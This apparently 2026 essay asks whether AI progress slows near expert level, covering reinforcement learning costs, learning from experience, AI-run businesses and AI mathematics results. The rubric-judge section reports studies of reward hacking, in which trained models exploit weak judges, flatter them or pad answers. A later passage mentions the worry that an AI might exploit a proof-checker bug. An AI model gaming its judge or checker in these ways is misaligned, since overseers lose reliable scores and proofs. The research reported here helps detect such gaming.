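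Training on checked answers can match the difficulty of the problems to the model's current ability. Cai and colleagues sort problems by how many attempts a model needs, from those it solves on the first try to those it can't solve in 256. They train the model on problems that are hard but that it sometimes solves, then sort the problems again for the improved model. Another method gives the model most of a known solution to finish, then gives it less and less of the solution. Because this method needs a known solution, it can't help directly with unsolved problems.

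Developers also need a supply of suitable problems. *ReSyn* (2026) describes training on artificially generated environments that pair each question with a program that checks the answer. This can work for graph colouring, for example, because a program can create puzzles of any size and quickly check a proposed colouring, even if nobody knows a solution. Such practice may not carry over to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks.

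Search can produce the first success. The simplest form is to make more attempts, as BroRL does. The table shows that this helps a lot at a success rate of 0.1% but little at one in a million. If a program can also check partial solutions, as a proof checker can, the system can drop a bad line of reasoning early and concentrate on better ones. In the 20-step example, a system that could check each step would need only about two tries per step, or 40 in all, instead of a million complete attempts. Few tasks allow exact checking at every step, but even occasional checks would greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

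### What the computation costs

In October 2025, Ord published a pessimistic estimate of how much computation reinforcement learning needs. He compared two charts that OpenAI had released with o1. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to answer questions, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Later figures for o3 fit this estimate, as its score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

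Ord then combined this with estimates of how extra thinking time compares with extra pre-training. He concluded that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pre-training, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap increase before this kind of progress became too expensive.

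Much of the improvement also came from longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning teaches a model to use well. Ord read one chart as showing that a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it came from. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, as Ord told 80,000 Hours. His example was a preview version of o3 that wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that a person would do for less than $5.

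Reinforcement learning takes so much computation partly because a long attempt earns a single score, worth at most one bit of information. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that, for the same computation, a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information from reinforcement learning as from predicting text. The information per token falls further as developers train models on longer tasks, where one attempt might take a million tokens.

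Bits don't measure how useful a signal is, though. The scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would fit in less than a megabyte, yet they produced all of its improvement in mathematics. That could mean the training mainly selected among skills R1-Zero already had. But AlphaGo Zero overtook every human player using the results of about 4.9 million games. A few million bits can therefore also be enough to build a skill from scratch when a program can work out the rest from exact rules.

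Newer studies have measured the returns directly. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test different ways of training and found that the success rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as computation *C* increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of computation needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times M gives 99%. The curve predicted later results well in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

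This apparent plateau applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training method. Larger models had higher ceilings, and better methods also raised the ceiling. For example, doing the last stage of the network's calculations with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%. The models also practised repeatedly on the same 50,000 or so problems, so some of the flattening may have occurred because they ran out of useful practice.

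The curve may not flatten over the range that developers use. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation, and the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to almost twice the computation, a run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while one that also used programming problems levelled off. Even the straight line means diminishing returns, because each equal gain requires multiplying computation by the same factor.

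### Slower progress or a higher price?

Training on checked answers takes far more compute than copying a stronger model, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so its alternative is training on more human text. Compared with that, reinforcement learning at first gave large gains for little compute. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of what its pre-training took. It multiplied the model's AIME score by five, while the extra pre-training that went into GPT-4.5 disappointed many people.

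So the fourth step in the argument for a slowdown, that effort achieves less through trial and error than through imitation, was false for mathematics when developers first switched from imitation to trial and error. It may be true now, since they have used up the easy increases in reinforcement learning. But Ord's millionfold figure assumes that methods stay the same, and it rests largely on one school competition and on charts without full scales. Leading models have kept improving since he wrote, though they have also become much larger.

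Nothing in the method makes learning harder at the human level in particular. The computation needed to learn to solve a problem depends on how often the model already solves it and how much computation each attempt takes. A model may learn more easily from a problem that defeats every expert than from one that any child can solve, if it solves the first once in a hundred attempts and the second once in a million. Where a program can check answers quickly, each improvement should therefore take more computation, but progress will not necessarily slow. It would slow if computing power and training methods stopped improving fast enough to offset this increase, or if developers ran out of problems that their models sometimes solve.

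## What happens where answers cannot be checked quickly?

A computer can check thousands of a model's programming attempts in a day, but it may take months to find out whether opening a café was a good idea. AI could still learn from experience in slow fields like this and go beyond human examples, but today's methods need so many attempts that progress would probably be much slower than in mathematics or programming. Progress could stay fast if AI could learn from far fewer attempts, or if developers found a quick substitute for the real result.

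### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect experience to replace human data as the main source of AI's skill. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. New theorems and technologies aren't in that data. An AI trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have had to test its ideas against the world to get further.

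Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn from long streams of interaction. A chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next, whereas a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adapt its advice. They also want grounded rewards, which measure the results of an action. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the system can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes is delicious, but it can if the score comes from people who eat the cake. Profits, exam results and error rates could also serve as rewards, and users could choose which ones matter for their goals.

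In this account, human knowledge does not limit how capable an agent can become, because the agent produces better experience as it improves. Silver and Sutton's best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker gives quick, exact feedback. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems, which mastered Go and many video games, never moved from simulations to open-ended problems. They also expect a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement because physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time.

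### Four conditions for useful experience

Learning from experience can do for other work what it did for Go only if four conditions hold. The system needs a score that reflects how good its action was, it needs that feedback quickly, and it must be able to make enough attempts. What it learns must also transfer to other tasks, or it will have to start again for each one.

The table compares a unit test (a small program that checks whether a piece of code does what it should) with a laboratory experiment and a business decision. The cycle times are illustrative and include both making the attempt and waiting for the result.

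| | Unit test | Laboratory experiment | Business decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Pass or fail, though tests miss some bugs | A measurement with some error | Profit, which also depends on luck and competitors |
| Time per cycle | 10 minutes | 1 week | 3 months |
| Cycles in a year | 52,560 | 52 | 4 |
| What limits the number of attempts | Computing power | Equipment and materials | Money, customers and the harm from mistakes |
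| Transfer | Good to similar code, less certain beyond it | Good to closely related questions | Weak when firms differ or markets change |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason in 10,400 rounds of training. At one round per cycle, that many would take about 72 days with the unit test, 200 years with the experiment and 2,600 years with the business decision. A developer could reduce the number of rounds by making more attempts in each, but it would still have to wait for the results of each round. Some cycles are far longer. A new drug needs years of testing before regulators approve it.

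The world offers plenty of signals, as Silver and Sutton say, but many are hard to learn from. They suggest, for example, that an AI working to limit global warming could use carbon dioxide measurements as its reward. Any one proposal would change carbon dioxide levels so little, and so slowly, that the measurements would hardly show whether it had worked.

### A hundred thousand cafés

Ord objected in a July 2026 interview that an AI learning by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one profitably. The number is illustrative, but it is reasonable for methods that need millions of attempts to learn competition mathematics.

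If a developer ran 100 cafés at a time and each trial took three months, 100,000 trials would take 250 years. Opening all 100,000 at once would cost $2.8 billion at $28,000 each, roughly what one real experiment started with. The largest technology companies could afford that, but the developer would still learn the results of only one round of decisions every three months, and many of the cafés would compete with each other for customers.

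In a real-world experiment, the San Francisco company Andon Labs put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café in April 2026. PBS's *The barista is human* describes how people make the coffee while the agent handles almost everything else, including hiring and stock. By June the café had lost 93.8% of its initial 300,000 kronor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of that money went on setting up the business. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café still made no profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

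The café is weak evidence about learning from experience, because the agent had little chance to learn. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee thought this happened because the agent's earlier orders had dropped out of the text it could process at one time. Andon also switched the underlying model from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The café is therefore mainly a test of how well skills learned elsewhere transfer to running a small business, and so far they have transferred poorly.

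Even an agent with a perfect memory would learn slowly from so few customers. Suppose a café averages ten sales a day and a new menu would raise that to eleven. Chance alone makes the daily count vary by about three. The café would have to try each menu for about 84 days before the expected difference was twice its standard error, so it could run only about two such tests a year. A chain of 168 similar cafés could collect as much data in a day. Running many copies of the agent therefore helps a great deal when a decision takes effect at once, but less with decisions such as whether to sign a ten-year lease.

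Some experience also takes calendar time to gain, however many copies of an AI there are. Ord compares a superintelligence trained in a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but isn't ready to run Apple. Senior people have lived through conflicts, mistakes and business cycles, and some important events happen only once a decade. Copies could pool what they learn, but none can learn from an event that hasn't happened yet. Ord guesses that getting from high intelligence to senior-level skill might take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

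### Could a better way of learning come from a data centre?

People have much better sample efficiency than AI, which means they learn more from the same amount of experience. They can learn to run a café without 100,000 failed attempts. Forethought argues that AI could match people's sample efficiency before it learns most jobs. AI systems would first become superhuman at AI research, using only computers, and would then invent a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does, or fewer. Developers would use that method to teach AI the rest of the jobs in the economy.

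A method developed on computer tasks might fail in messier work, but Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same training method can produce a champion at either game. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images and for controlling robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. Developers could also test whether a method that works on code and mathematics transfers to accounting software or *World of Warcraft*.

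Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, raised a similar possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress, because AI will often have to learn unusual cases inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences and people may not want to be test subjects. But he and Cotra agree that it would count against this view if skills from games transferred well to open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. Either would make Narayanan much less confident in it.

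Forethought's distinction between networks and learning methods is sound, but all its examples are successes. The method that worked for chess and Go depended on exact rules and a clear winner, and it didn't work as well for business. A method could transfer perfectly between kinds of software and still do badly when rewards come late and depend mostly on luck. Developers could check for this in advance by adding delays and noise to the computer tasks, which would be a harder test than switching from one program to another.

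The argument also assumes that AI can first become superhuman at AI research. Forethought admits that a shortage of data might significantly delay this, because few records show good judgement about which experiments to run, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only partly to other tasks. Forethought is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved. But AI research gets faster feedback than most businesses do, because many experiments are programs that produce a score.

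If the new method arrives and needs only a thousandth as many attempts, Ord's 100,000 cafés become 100, which a developer could run at the same time. This would remove most of his objection, but not the part about calendar time, because it would still take just as long to see whether a café's customers come back.

Forethought's plan for collecting data has the same limit. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. But none of those recordings would show how a decision turned out five months later. They would also show only human-level work, so learning from them would be catch-up progress. An AI trained on all of them would still need its own trials to find better ways of running a business than anyone has tried. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within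 a year of its rapid improvement at AI research. This is therefore easier to believe if AI only has to match human workers than if it has to go far beyond them.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers can avoid waiting for the real result by having another AI judge the answer. The judge can score an essay or a piece of medical advice in seconds, and often uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for that particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight *w* and a mark *c*, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. One version of their reward is:

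reward = Σ w × c / Σ w

Essential rubric criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a specified mistake is worth 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one mistake to avoid. An answer that only meets the essential criteria and avoids the mistake gets 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. If the judge wrongly credits it with the important criterion too, it gets 0.92, and training strengthens whatever in the answer misled the judge.

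Gunjal and colleagues tested several rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. The rubric methods in the table give the judge the whole rubric, and it returns a single score.

| How the model trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
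| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics worked much better than imitation here, which suggests that a system can use expert knowledge to improve without copying what experts write. The AI-written rubrics were worse without a reference answer, so part of their value came from knowledge that a person or a stronger model already had. A developer at the frontier would have to write rubrics for questions that nobody can answer well.

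The HealthBench scores may also exaggerate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini, the small model that judged answers during training, also graded the main tests. But rubric training raised scores on multiple-choice science questions too, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's score without a rubric. Learning what a judge prefers doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, so at least some of the gain was probably real.

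Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much models exploit the judge. They trained a model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, and had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers. Among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied, they measured the share that all three other judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

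In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score after 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics left things out. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when using the rubric, but the original model's when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Other models learn to flatter the judge, praise their own work or write at length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

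Researchers are working on remedies. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one template. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends exact automatic checks for as many criteria as possible. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which mixing checkable problems with rubric-graded questions worked better than using either alone.

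AI judges provide fast feedback on an almost unlimited number of attempts, but that feedback is less reliable. Silver and Sutton would say that AI judges also bring back the human ceiling, since a system can't discover a strategy that its judge undervalues. That ceiling may be well above the best human work, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. It will be lowest where even experts can't tell a good idea from a bad one until someone tries it, as with a new drug or an unusual business.

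### Has slow feedback held AI back so far?

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, November 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak reasoned that progress would slow if language models had to run experiments or act in the world to become more intelligent, much as students eventually run out of textbooks and must make their own discoveries. But he saw no sign of a slowdown, even though models were increasingly acting on their own. The length of software tasks they could complete was still doubling every several months, and the pace had recently increased.

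Software work is the quickest to check, so this trend is weak evidence about fields where checks are slow, and Barak doesn't know whether it extends to physical work. He suspects that messy conditions reduce the length of the tasks models can handle by a constant factor. If that factor were eight and task lengths doubled every six months, models would be 18 months behind on messy work but would improve at it just as fast as at clean work. If the factor instead grows with task length, because the results of longer tasks come later and are less certain, models would also improve more slowly at messy work.

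In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it so far include tests with simulated vending machines and the Stockholm café. To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would have to give successive models the same messy job many times and wait months for each set of results.

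## Did AI slow down in mathematics after matching human experts?

AI progress in mathematics has shown no sign of slowing so far. AI systems first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, and by December 2026 AI had solved or helped solve several of the most famous open problems. Mathematics is the most direct test of the slowdown argument because it is the first broad intellectual field in which language models have gone from student level to results that no person had found. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof.

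### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of the 42 points, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took days to solve some of them. A year later, The Sociable reports, an OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold. It missed only the sixth problem. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the model's developers say the gap between competition problems and research is humbling.

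In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tested that gap with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research. Publicly available AI models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran an internal model on the problems with some human supervision and, after hearing from experts, judged that at least five of its proofs were probably correct.

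Epoch AI's FrontierMath also uses problems with known answers. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

| Date | What AI systems did, alone or with mathematicians | Had people already solved it? |
|---|---|---|
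| July 2024 | Silver standard at the Olympiad | Yes |
| July 2025 | Gold standard at the Olympiad | Yes |
| July 2025 | About 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Probably at least 5 of the 10 First Proof problems | Yes, but not in print |
| May 2026 | Disproved the unit distance conjecture | No |
| July 2026 | Disproved the Jacobian conjecture | No |
| September 2026 | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes |
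| October 2026 | Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | No |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP | No |
| December 2026 | Settled the invariant subspace problem | No |

The Jacobian conjecture is about when a function built from polynomials has an inverse that is also built from polynomials. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample to it with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A colleague had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the counterexample.

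Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, along with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson described both proofs in his November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science. It implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a large matrix, although the very similar determinant is easy to compute.

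The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude built one that doesn't, in a five-page paper. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed proof checkers, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

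### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the spacing to a fifth of a unit raises the count to 268. Points five steps apart along a row or column are then one unit apart, and so are points separated by three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

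Larger grids with finer spacing give more pairs per point, but the number rises extremely slowly. OpenAI explains that most mathematicians believed such grids were essentially the best possible. If so, the largest number of pairs would be about *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The model found arbitrarily large arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

Nine mathematicians then checked and shortened the argument. Alon, Bloom and colleagues say it relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by number theorists. So people had supplied the question and many of the ideas, and the model found that they could be combined. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said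 it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error in that estimate to the zeta function, which encodes the primes. If no zero of the function has a real part above θ, the error is at most about *x* to the power θ, ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis is that θ can be 1/2, the lowest value possible. For the primes up to 10¹⁶, this would limit the error to about 10⁸.

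In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reported that the model had raised the proven minimum share of zeros with real part exactly 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

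On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved such a limit for any number below 1. The result reduces the possible error in estimating the number of primes up to 10¹⁶ to roughly 10¹⁴, which is still a million times what the Riemann hypothesis allows. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this much without proving the whole hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis six weeks later.

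In his announcement, reproduced at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and found the right setting for them in the real one. He writes that Claude then took the lead and "far outpaced me near the finish line". In the step he expected to astonish other mathematicians most, Claude proposed how many times to repeat a certain construction.

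Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so volunteers checked more than the logic. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests:

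1. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing one of those two checkers. People had started to find more bugs in Lean's kernel with the help of AI, and some worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to.

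Checking a proof in Lean doesn't guarantee that a written version is sound. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The study found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version, but this also means hardly anyone understands it yet.

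### How long did it take to get past the experts?

Whether AI slowed down depends on what counts as expert level. AI produced its first major original result ten months after reaching Olympiad gold, but Olympiad medallists are gifted students, so this overstates the interval for professional mathematicians. The result came three months after First Proof, where an internal model probably solved half of a set of specialists' own problems. If expert level means solving nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, models disproved two famous conjectures before any of them reached it.

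AI started making discoveries in mathematics while it still had plenty to learn from experts, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the slowdown argument.

Leech and colleagues recall that in October 2021, AI systems still struggled with simple grade-school word problems. AI reached Olympiad gold a little under four years later. A gifted student takes perhaps ten years to make the same progress, and might need another ten to prove something that specialists consider a major result. If AI had kept its earlier pace, measured in these student years, the second stretch would also have taken nearly four years. If its pace had fallen to a third, as growth does in a very successful catch-up economy once it reaches the frontier, the second stretch would have taken about eleven years. It actually took ten months, far less than a lasting slowdown would imply, although student years are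 a crude unit because what is hard for people may be easy for AI.

Forecasters did not expect this either. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved around 2035, and as recently as July the date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably really expected a somewhat earlier date, though still much later than 2026.

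Nobody can measure how much harder the Riemann hypothesis is than the unit distance conjecture, so we can't calculate how fast AI has progressed in mathematics since May 2026. Famous results have become more frequent, but companies have also been competing to produce them.

### How often does AI fail?

In August 2026, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* pointed out that a list of successes can make a weak method look strong. OpenAI had just published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, without revealing how many others its model had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster, passed on a rumour that the model had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%.

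Better figures exist for some other sets of problems. By May 2025, a team had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

The largest set is OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 (9%) of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given to the model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried. Most of the other results cover only special cases. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably for a different selection of problems. When they wrote, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean.

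The cost of each solution depends mostly on the cost of failed attempts. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computation needed to find all ten August solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, or $200 each. If the rumour is right and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole search cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. For October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. On the same assumption about failures, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. That is a small fraction of a mathematician's yearly salary, but it excludes the cost of training the model.

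So the best models still can't solve a typical open problem. But a low success rate isn't evidence of a slowdown, because a year earlier the rate for problems of this kind was presumably close to zero. Selective reporting also doesn't explain the Riemann hypothesis result very well. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, until it solved the one that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

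A fixed list of problems would give better evidence of whether progress has slowed than individual successes do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats individual successes as an existence proof and describes a set of open problems, graded by importance, on which Epoch AI tests each new leading model. Epoch AI runs every model four times per problem with the same token budget, and counts a solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it. If progress slows, the number of problems newly solved each year should fall well before the list runs out.

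### Why was there no visible slowdown?

Proof checkers probably explain much of this, because they give training a reward that is almost never wrong. They also let a system work for a long time without drifting into error. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents began translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and finished in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. This was catch-up progress, since mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but few other fields could give an AI eleven days of reliable feedback.

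Perfect feedback is only part of the explanation, though. OpenAI's Olympiad team trained its model with general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and did not use formal proofs. The unit distance solution was also an ordinary written argument that people had to check.

Spending on computation rose too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computation, which combines larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate it grew about sevenfold between Olympiad gold and the unit distance result, but it had been growing about that fast for a decade. If each tenfold increase had started to produce much less improvement at expert level, progress should still have slowed. A sudden, large increase in spending on mathematics may have masked such a drop, and companies don't publish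 the figures that would rule this out.

The slowdown argument holds up best if mathematics contained many known techniques that nobody had combined. A model can read every subfield, which no person can do. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, suspected that modern methods could solve many of the obscure ones. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people discovered that a solution had existed for years. The unit distance proof fits this pattern, as does the 7/8 result, whose write-up describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

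If that is the main reason, AI has been using up a limited supply of easy combinations and should slow down once they are gone. The evidence since October weakly suggests otherwise, because new results have quickly been used to produce others. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the 7/8 result. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis begins with something OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later. AI also hasn't mainly been finding isolated exceptions, since only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples.

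### Choosing questions and building theories

Ord argued in July 2026 that proving things is only part of mathematics. There are infinitely many statements to prove, so mathematicians also have to choose which are interesting. He ranks inventing new concepts and whole subjects, such as Claude Shannon's information theory, higher still. He thought current AI had not shown this kind of creativity. When calculators and algebra software took over parts of the work, mathematicians moved on to the rest.

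The results since then are much stronger than anything he had seen, but nearly all of them answer questions that people had asked. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is a small exception, because Claude improved a different result from the one it had been asked for. AI systems can also rank existing problems by importance, though that is easier than thinking of a good new one. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the 500 open problems that AI systems judged most important, and the October release solved or partly solved 90 of them.

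There is somewhat more evidence of new methods. One version of Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's model gave a proof that doesn't need such a formula, although the proof depends on two other new results from the same release. The Riemann proof may contain deeper ideas, which the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining. Until that happens, it will be hard to say whether Alpöge and Claude found a new theory or an enormous combination of old ones.

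Nobody has a good test of whether AI can build new mathematical theory. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* acknowledged in 2025 that it could not measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures or generalises existing results. A proof checker can't help, because a useless definition is as valid in Lean as a fruitful one. Mathematicians find out whether a concept is useful by working with it, often for years, so feedback is slower for theory-building than for proving theorems. If AI progress does slow down anywhere in mathematics, it will probably be in theory-building.

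## Do general measures of AI ability bend near expert level?

The two best-known general measures of AI ability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no slowdown near expert level. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, while models went from school mathematics to new theorems. But both measures depend heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and a slowdown that began in the second half of 2026 would be too recent to see.

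### How units can bend a curve

Percentage scores flatten near 100, and people usually write tests on which experts can answer most questions, so a graph of accuracy tends to bend near expert level even if the system is improving steadily.

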